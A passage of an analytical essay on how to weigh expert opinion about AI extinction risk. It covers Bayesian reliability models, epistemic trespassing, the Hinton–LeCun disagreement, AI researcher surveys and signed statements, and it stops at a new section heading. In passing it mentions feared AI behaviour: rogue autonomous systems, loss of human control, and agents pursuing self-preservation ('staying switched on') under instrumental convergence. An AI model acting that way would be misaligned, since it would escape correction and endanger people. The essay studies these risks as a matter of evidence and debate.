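Probability theory can replace Walton's pass-or-fail test with a degree of support. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) recast an earlier scheme for the argument as a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which a change in the probability of one affects the probabilities of others. The variables include the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, they asked people to rate how convincing a claim was when an expert's opinion supported it, and the ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. People therefore seem to combine these considerations roughly as the theory recommends, though they may start from wrong inputs, such as a mistaken belief about how much Hinton knows.

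A simpler model, with only two numbers, is enough to show the main effects. Suppose an expert answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a claim H is true. With probability r the expert is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise the expert says "yes" with probability a, whatever the truth. If H is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable expert or from an unreliable one who happens to say it:

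P(yes | H) = r + (1 − r)a

If H is false, a reliable expert says "no", so a "yes" can come only from an unreliable one:

P(yes | not-H) = (1 − r)a

The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore

[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

If r and a are both 0.5, this is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A listener who begins at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. The "yes" changes them to 3 to 19, which is about 14%.

Now a second expert, who is independent of the first and has the same r and a, says "no". By the same reasoning, the ratio for a "no" is 0.25/0.75, or one-third, so the odds return to 1 to 19 and the listener's probability returns to 5%. The two equal and opposite opinions cancel, leaving the listener with the prior, although people often treat a split between experts as if it put the probability at 50%.

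The other values below are also invented. They show how much depends on r and a when the prior is 5%.

| r | a | Ratio for "yes" | 5% becomes, after "yes" | 5% becomes, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 10% | 0.5% |

The claim was so improbable to begin with that even an expert with a 90% chance of being reliable only raises the listener's estimate to 50%. In the last two rows, which vary the expert's temperament, a "yes" from someone who tends to say "no" is much stronger evidence than one from a habitual alarmist. This may be why Hinton's warning persuaded people who had not believed earlier ones. He had spent his career building neural networks, so he seemed unlikely to call them dangerous without good reason. The LessWrong essay mentions a friend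 of its author who had found the worriers' arguments unconvincing but shifted his views sharply after hearing Hinton in May 2023.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* would put most experts roughly in the first row. He argues that experts making judgements under uncertainty do little better than novices or even chance, and that they suffer from much the same biases. Walton replies that an appeal to an expert is a provisional argument, and that Mizrahi wrongly treats it as deductive or statistical. But provisional arguments still vary in strength, so this reply does little to help a listener decide how far to change their mind. A better reply is that r varies enormously between fields. Astronomers, for example, are almost never wrong about eclipses. Mizrahi's evidence is most troubling where uncertainty is greatest, and thirty-year forecasts about AI are among the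 most uncertain.

Another, less comfortable consequence of the model is that when two experts contradict each other, a listener who knows nothing else about them can come to trust one more than the other for sharing the listener's initial view. The two experts can't both be reliable. Suppose again that r and a are 0.5 and that the listener starts out thinking the claim 5% likely to be true. After the experts disagree, there is still a 95% chance that the claim is false, and if it is false, the expert who said "no" is reliable with probability 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. The listener should therefore think it 63% likely that this expert is reliable, but only 3% likely that the expert who said "yes" is. A listener who started at 95% would reach the opposite conclusion by the same steps.

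This may explain some of the contempt in the AI debate. A listener who finds extinction far-fetched will reasonably conclude that Hinton is unreliable on the subject, and one who finds it likely will conclude the same about LeCun. Neither can then use the favoured expert's reliability as further evidence for their view, because they judged the expert reliable on the basis of that view.

Experts do not usually answer "yes" or "no". Hinton gave a probability of 10–20%, which is a reason for someone at 1% to raise their estimate and for someone at 60% to lower it. The model can't represent that. It also defines a reliable expert as one who gives the right answer, and nobody can know today whether AI will have killed everyone by the 2050s. If H is the extinction itself, r is close to zero for every expert. The model makes more sense if H is the claim that a well-informed person would put the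 risk at 10% or more. Hinton would say "yes" to that and LeCun would say "no", and their reliability would depend on how well each of them judges the evidence.

### What the expertise is in

Whether an expert's word is evidence depends on what they are an expert in. Claims about AI risk can draw on at least three kinds of expertise: how to build neural networks, how technologies develop over decades, and how systems that do not yet exist would behave. Hinton and LeCun are among the world's leading authorities on the first. Their prizes are little evidence of expertise in the second, and nobody has experience with the third.

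*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. Its first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When the evidence went against him, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

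Most trespassing is less obvious than this. Many questions are what Ballantyne calls hybridized, meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, it takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to work out what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. How likely AI is to cause the next mass extinction looks like a hybridized question too. The answer depends on what machines will be able to do, but also on whether companies will deploy dangerous systems, whether governments will react in time and how hard it is to kill eight billion people.

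Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer and thinks each rarely works. The trespasser may claim that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, but outsiders are badly placed to know this. The trespasser may claim to have conclusive evidence already, but then it is odd that the experts still disagree. Or the trespasser may claim that their skills transfer to the new field. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, and many doubt that skills transfer to very different fields. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted quickly when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But in another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure.

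By this reasoning, Hinton's knowledge should carry over fairly well to the next generation of neural networks, which will probably resemble the present one, but much less well to the behaviour of governments. The same limit applies to LeCun's prediction that people will catch failures while they are still small. Ballantyne's argument is therefore a reason to give less weight to confident predictions from both sides.

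He does allow experts to make conditional claims and let others judge whether the condition holds. Hinton would stay close to his own field if he said that networks will outdo people provided that companies keep training larger ones. LeCun would stay close to his if he said that engineers can test guardrails at each step provided that progress is gradual. Experts can also work with people from the other fields. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have a good defence more often than most philosophers allow, but only if they also have a refined sense of whom to defer to and how. If Hinton did lower his figure out of respect for colleagues who disagree, he was doing something like this.

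*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* applies similar doubts to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. They backed neural networks through a long period of little progress, when most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and they turned out to be right. But the essay argues that they were right partly for the wrong reason. They liked neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, whereas the networks probably succeed because of the rich mathematical representations they form. Like almost everyone else, the pioneers also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. The essay concludes that they deserve more weight than most other sources, but that no individual deserves as much weight on this question as a leading expert would on most other questions.

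That conclusion seems about right, but one step towards it is doubtful. A footnote discounts the views of Judea Pearl, a worrier, and Melanie Mitchell, a sceptic, because their own approaches to AI never achieved what neural networks have. This is even-handed, but success at building systems tests the first kind of expertise, and the essay's main point is that the first kind may not carry over to the others. Mitchell could be wrong about how to build AI and still be right about how slowly it will arrive.

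In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky goes further and denies that the relevant experts exist. He was writing in 2021 as a head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and his subject was when transformative AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. He drew on studies in machine learning, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and found that no job or credential qualifies a person to put them together. He compared the task to predicting the winner of an election, which is not what academic political scientists mainly do. He also objected to relying on AI researchers alone, because they know only part of the story and building AI is a different activity from forecasting it. He likened this to asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change.

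If Karnofsky is right, nobody passes Walton's field question, including any expert cited in reply. A sceptic who dismisses Hinton as a mere computer scientist cannot then rely on LeCun. Hinton's opinion is still evidence, because some of the premises are about neural networks and he knows a great deal about those, but it is weaker evidence than his opinion on a neural network that already exists.

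### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio disagree despite having very similar training. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio later worked under LeCun on a machine for reading handwriting on cheques. The three shared a prize for the same body of work.

According to a comment by the LessWrong essay's writer, Hinton's worry began when he tried to find a method of learning more like the brain's. He came to think that backpropagation would be better than any method that imitated the brain. If so, machines may overtake people by a route that has little to do with how people think. In May 2023, jai reports, Hinton said of advanced AI that "it could figure out how to kill humans" and doubted whether anyone could solve the problem. In September 2026 he still called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade a reasonable estimate.

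Bengio set out his position in the same month of 2023, defining a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, and perhaps endanger the species. His warning is broader than Hinton's claim about extinction, and a person could accept it without accepting Hinton's number. Yudkowsky and Soares's website still lists Bengio with Hinton as outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence.

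LeCun has not changed his view either. In the 2026 interview with Forlini, he said he had "zero concerns" about extinction. His reasons are the ones he gave on Fridman's podcast: gradual progress, guardrails, and good systems to fight bad ones. He has also argued from expertise, saying in a remark quoted by jai that people who are terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models".

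jai replies that Hinton and Bengio build AI models, and that the heads of the leading AI companies have voiced concern as well. This disposes of the idea that only outsiders worry. It does not refute LeCun's word "rarely", which a few famous exceptions cannot do. Only a count of researchers could settle that. And even if LeCun is right about the numbers, he is relying on Ballantyne's third defence, that skill at building carries over to skill at predicting what the thing will do to the world.

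None of the three reasons depends on a disputed fact about present-day networks. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether people will stay in control as the systems improve, so their shared expertise doesn't settle the question. People sometimes count this as two against one in favor of the worriers. With r and a at 0.5 and three independent opinions, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3, the same as for a single "yes". Since Hinton and Bengio are not fully independent, it should be somewhat lower.

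*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* draws a different lesson. It argues that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree like this about their own machines, so AI must be an immature field, and that it is alarming that companies are building such powerful systems before anyone understands them. The first conclusion is sound, but the second depends on the systems being dangerous, which is one of the things LeCun denies. Scientists in an immature field also have less authority, whether they raise the alarm or dismiss it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this, because they advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, although they open their case by citing Hinton's Nobel Prize.

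### Whether the argument makes the authority redundant

Yudkowsky gave a theoretical reason for that advice in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a man called Arthur who hears two surprising statements about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent, neither of whom gives any reasons. Arthur sensibly judges the geologist's statement 90% probable and the boy's 10%. He then hears two surprising statements about physics, one with a detailed explanation and references and the other with an argument full of unsupported leaps. Now the quality of the explanation matters, and Yudkowsky holds that once Arthur fully knows the arguments, he can learn very little more from the standing of the person who gave them.

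Screening off is an idea from probability theory. A fire makes smoke, and the smoke sets off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm has reason to believe there is a fire. But someone who can already see exactly how much smoke there is learns nothing more about the fire from the alarm, because the alarm responds only to the smoke. Yudkowsky treats expert opinion as the alarm. The truth of a claim makes good arguments for it available, and the good arguments lead experts to believe it. In symbols,

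P(H | argument and authority) = P(H | argument)

The equation holds only if two conditions are met. First, the expert must have no grounds for the belief beyond the argument the listener has heard. Experts often know more than they say. A researcher who has trained hundreds of networks may have a sense of what they are likely to do that never comes up in an interview, and a good one will also have looked for objections that the listener would never think of. Second, the listener must be able to tell how good the argument is. For a layperson who can't, the expert's word is the best evidence available. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophical paper on rival experts, calls it "extremely unpromising" for laypeople to settle disputes between experts by assessing the issue themselves, because the experts have so much more training.

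Yudkowsky's advice therefore suits people who can follow the technical arguments, but is risky for those who only think they can. Ballantyne points out that people who lack the knowledge to judge well usually also lack the knowledge to notice that they can't. A fluent essay by a worrier or a sceptic may persuade such readers because they don't see what it leaves out.

A layperson can defer to an expert on some steps of an argument about AI risk and judge others independently, because only some of them require specialist knowledge. Predicting whether a larger network is likely to develop a particular ability does require it, and a layperson who rejects Hinton's view on that question because of a blog post is probably making a mistake. But a historian or a trade unionist may know as much as Hinton about whether rival companies would slow down after a minor accident. And anyone can see that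 people cannot learn from an accident that kills everyone, or that LeCun's comparison with the turbojet assumes that the early accidents will be small enough to survive.

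## Counting experts: surveys, panels and signed statements

LeCun's remark that the people terrified of AGI are rarely the ones who build AI models is a claim about numbers, and so is the worriers' usual reply that most experts take the danger seriously. Quoting one more famous scientist can't settle either claim. That requires counting experts, and the result depends on the choice of experts, the wording of the question and who answers.

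### Two dates for nearly the same event

The best-known count comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered that October. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper two years later. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Newspapers that presented the results that autumn as what AI researchers think were therefore reporting views almost two years old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round had 1,198 more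 respondents.

The survey asks when two milestones will become feasible. "High-level machine intelligence" means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round.

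| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation should be close together. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to go. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs reminds people how many tasks each one involves.

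The form of the question also affects the forecasts. The researchers asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 50%, and the other half how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. For machines that can do every task, those asked for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

A worrier can therefore use the survey to say that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people in 17 years, and a sceptic can use it to say 93 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead. It pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either figure alone, but the range averages two answers that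 cannot both be right.

None of these dates is for AGI in the sense of machines that can do nearly all intellectual work. Such machines might be unable to lay bricks, or might cost more than the people they could replace. Looser definitions give much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed.

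Changes between rounds are better evidence than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in 2024. AI Impacts widened its pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this does not seem to explain the first shift, because respondents from the original two held much the same opinions as the rest. A debater can safely say that AI researchers' expectations have moved earlier, but has much weaker grounds for saying that they expect AGI in any particular year.

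### What "a 5% chance of extinction" reports

The figures on extinction are the ones that make headlines. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. It asked every respondent to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent one of three direct questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

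| Question in 2023 | Gave 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 38% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 47% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 41% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 51% | 10% |

The last row is peculiar because the narrower question drew the higher median. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. But different people answered the two questions. The share who said 10% or more was 47% for one question and 51% for the other, and a gap that small between groups of this size could easily be chance. Because people seem to choose round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share passes half.

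The same thing may have happened between 2023 and 2024. The mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%, which on its own would suggest growing alarm among researchers. In both rounds the mean was far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more when the three direct questions are taken together.

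Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the 2023 survey median as a conclusion the researchers shared. Half of them gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less, and many of their answers were far from 5%. The article also left out disempowerment and described the 5% as the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, although the question about control had a median of 10%.

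Leaving out disempowerment matters because nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace says that some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and that it seems common for AI researchers to worry more about those. A researcher who expects people to survive but machines to make all the important decisions might answer 10% while thinking literal extinction very unlikely.

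### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

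Dietterich is right that an answer that assumes the machines will exist is not a forecast. If a researcher thinks they have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of being disastrous if they do, the forecast is 5%, and quoting the 10% by itself doubles it. But only the question with five outcomes made this assumption, and its mean was 9%. The direct questions produced higher numbers without it, with a mean of 16.2% for the general one. The assumption therefore does not explain the alarming results.

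The same comparison gives some support to his wider complaint that asking about extinction promotes the idea. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and anything equally severe, so people should have given them at least as high a probability as they gave in answer to the direct question, but they gave a lower one. The obvious difference is that one question offered four other outcomes, some of them pleasant, while the direct question asked only for the probability of a catastrophe.

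An experiment by Karger and colleagues in 2023, which Grace and colleagues discuss, shows how much the way a question is asked can change the answers. They asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace replies that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0% or 1% on a form rather than 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have more practice with small probabilities, give similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a fair reply for the median, but nobody has run the experiment on AI researchers.

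Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to answer. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, then only about 9% of all the researchers invited would put it at 5% or more, compared with 58% of those who answered. If everyone who ignored it would have put the chance at 5% or more, the share would be about 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone doesn't rule out anything in between, so the case for the survey has to rest on why people answered.

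AI Impacts makes that case in some detail. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which counts against the idea that sceptics quit in disgust. Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", Grace found that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

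This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result by themselves. The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because when many answers cluster at 5%, two groups can have the same median even if one is much more worried. Dietterich was also evidently not the only person who stayed away for reasons related to his opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Twelve replied, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences that they expected such research to have.

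Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the invitation list omitted the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suggested that senior people have too much email to answer surveys. The 2024 round probably also underrepresents the people closest to the most advanced systems, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

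### How the answer changes with who is asked

Groups of experts differ by a factor of more than sixty in their estimates of the danger. The first two rows below come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues summarise. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting events, whatever their profession.

| Who answered | Danger | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
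| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| Authors at AI venues, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The wording and the passage of time account for some of this, since the bottom rows include disempowerment, but they probably don't explain all of it. The 59 safety leaders answered before a summit on existential risk, and the figure covers only those who agreed to publication. Their mean was 34%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Audiences select themselves even more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard put the chance at around 50% before hearing it,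 although their question added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded.

People worried about AI will say that safety researchers give higher estimates of the risk because they have studied it, while sceptics will say that they studied it because they already believed in it. Either process could produce the same survey results.

Selection alone could produce a large difference in opinion between safety researchers and the field as a whole. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are worried, and that one in ten of the worried goes into safety work, compared with one in two hundred of the others. There would then be 100 worried safety researchers and 45 unworried ones, so 69% of safety researchers would be worried, against 10% of the whole field, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind. People who spend their careers studying acupuncture probably think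 better of it than most doctors do, for much the same reason.

But a doctor who has never read a trial of acupuncture is not an ideal judge either. If there is a good argument that AI is dangerous, people who haven't heard it will underestimate the danger, and a survey that leaves out safety specialists to stay neutral will count mostly those people. AI researchers in general are also self-selected, since few people devote their lives to a technology they expect to make little progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may overrepresent those who are optimistic about the field's potential.

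Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure the effect of unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who claimed to know it well or fairly well. Elsewhere the paper reports that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% therefore knew at least a little about it, and more than 37% must have heard of it. Debaters who repeat the abstract's claim make AI researchers seem less familiar with the idea than they said they were.

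Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in their opinions. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But the same correlation would appear if people who find the danger far-fetched don't bother to read about it. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely moved. This is only mild evidence against his explanation, because people can't learn much of the literature in a few minutes.

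His explanation also depends most on the AI safety workers in his sample, but that group is too small, and drawn too heavily from one programme, to represent the profession. They made up about 9% of respondents, and most came through the fellowship in Cambridge where Field did the study. Their average scores on all nine statements about AI are exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

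### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The question doesn't mention extinction, so it avoids Dietterich's objection. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk.

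The team announced the result under the heading *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) and answered that their survey "suggests not". That goes too far, because people can be concerned about a risk without naming it as their biggest worry. Most homeowners would name damp, the roof or the mortgage before fire, yet most of them also pay for fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still answer "misinformation", because misinformation is happening now.

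The AI Impacts respondents show this pattern. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Neither survey refutes the other. Sceptics misread the 3% if they cite it as the share of researchers who believe in the danger, and worriers misread the 51% who gave a chance of 10% or more if they cite it as the share whose main fear is extinction.

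AI Impacts criticises its rival's methods. It reports that only 4% of those invited replied, that the team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, and that the team discarded about a fifth of the completed answers. These are reasons for caution about the 3%, but they give little reason to think the true figure is large, since it would have to be many times higher before existential risk became a common first answer.

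### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to make predictions, repeatedly surveys the same experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. In a survey that began in April 2026, it asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

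This milestone is much narrower than AGI, since a system could do a day's programming and still fail at most other intellectual work. People who expect rapid progress do not necessarily expect disaster. The superforecasters expected the milestone sooner than the experts did, but in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had thought extinction from AI much less likely than the AI experts had.

The results of a well-designed panel can still be misreported. In 2025 the institute asked the experts what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that its "rapid" AI progress scenario was the one closest to reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a probability, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported it as "only a 23% chance". The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP,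 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's forum post about the project, welcomed the correction and gave much of the credit to a critic who writes under the name titotal.

Two experts with opposite expectations could both answer 23%. One is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous, with 23% of the panel seeing rapid progress and the rest something slower, so this expert puts the chance of a majority for the rapid scenario at zero. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. If an expert's 23% is an average over the possibilities, the chance of a majority for the rapid scenario could be anything from zero to about 46%. It would be about 46% if a bare majority would choose that scenario 46% of the time and nobody would choose it the rest of the time.

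Panellists choose the closest scenario on offer, so even a unanimous vote would not mean that the scenario had come true. The 23% did not measure experts' doubts about rapid progress, and any sceptic who quoted it as proof of those doubts was mistaken. The institute corrected its report after a critic explained the problem.

Matching numbers can also mislead when they measure different things. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, then says that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The experts were estimating the chance, without further safeguards, of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so an AI that ruined a few large banks without hurting anybody would count. NDTV explains the definition, but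 a reader who remembers only the two 10% figures will think that 270 experts agree with Hinton.

### What a signature adds

A signed statement gives no percentages. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Many well-known AI scientists signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

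People with very different views can sign the sentence because it is short and contains no date, probability or policy. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 90% could sign, and so could somebody who puts it at 1%, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is worth some attention. Citing the signatories in support of a high probability, or of a halt to AI development, attributes opinions to them that many may not hold.

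People who sign the same letter have often read the same essays, gone to the same conferences and worked in the same companies, so if one of them has made a mistake, others have probably made it too. Hundreds of signatures therefore don't multiply into near-certainty, as they would if each were a separate piece of evidence, like the single expert's "yes" in the reliability model.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that *n* people each estimate some quantity, that the variance of each person's error is σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and divides the total by *n*²:

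variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 350 people with a correlation of 0.3, this is 350 / (1 + 349 × 0.3) = 350/105.7, or about 3.3.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
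|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 350 | 350 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between people's errors is ρ, the effective number of independent opinions never rises above 1/ρ, however many people join. With a correlation of 0.3, the first ten people supply most of the information that ten thousand would. One dissenter from another field may add more information than the next thousand people who join, because the dissenter makes different mistakes.

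Nobody has measured the correlation for AI researchers, so the 0.3 is only an illustration, and a signature is not a numerical estimate. The formula also overstates the weight of a letter because it assumes that the 350 people are a fair sample. Signatories are on the list because they agree, and a letter doesn't record how many people read it and didn't sign. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its 2024 survey. If only 2% of them held some opinion, and all of those signed a letter in favour of it, the letter would have 397 names.

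The formula applies to surveys as well. A larger sample measures AI researchers' opinions more precisely, but it does little to make their collective judgment more accurate, because 2,778 people trained in the same methods share many of the same blind spots.

Signatures are much better at refuting sweeping denials. If someone claims that no serious scientist worries about extinction, or that only outsiders do, a few names are enough to show this is false. The 2023 statement did this very effectively because its signatories included leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts makes a similar point about its survey. People used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true. Signatories have also committed themselves in public, so anyone can ask them later what they meant and what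 they have done about it.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 concerns the speed of development, as its title indicates, so it is a statement about what to do, like the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower and faster progress each got 34%, and 29% preferred the current speed. A list of names therefore reveals little about the profession's views on this subject, since either the slower or the faster camp could have supplied enough signatories for many such letters.

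Opinion may have shifted since then. Playtech reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey of October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. Those questions were about the most advanced systems, not AI in general, and including people who favoured stopping makes the group larger. Even in a perfectly random sample of 103 people, the 40% figure could be off by nine or ten points through chance alone.

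## What past predictions say about credibility

People often respond to forecasts about AI by saying that the forecasters were wrong before. Sceptics cite the computer scientists of the 1960s who promised thinking machines within a generation, while people worried about AI cite the sceptics who said language models would never do things that they now do every day. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson can get, so this argument is reasonable in principle. But its strength depends on whether the earlier mistakes were made by the same person, by others in the same profession or merely by people on the same side. If Hinton misjudged something in 2016, that bears directly on how far to trust him, but the mistakes of scientists two generations older bear on him only if he makes forecasts the way they did.

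### The promises of the 1960s

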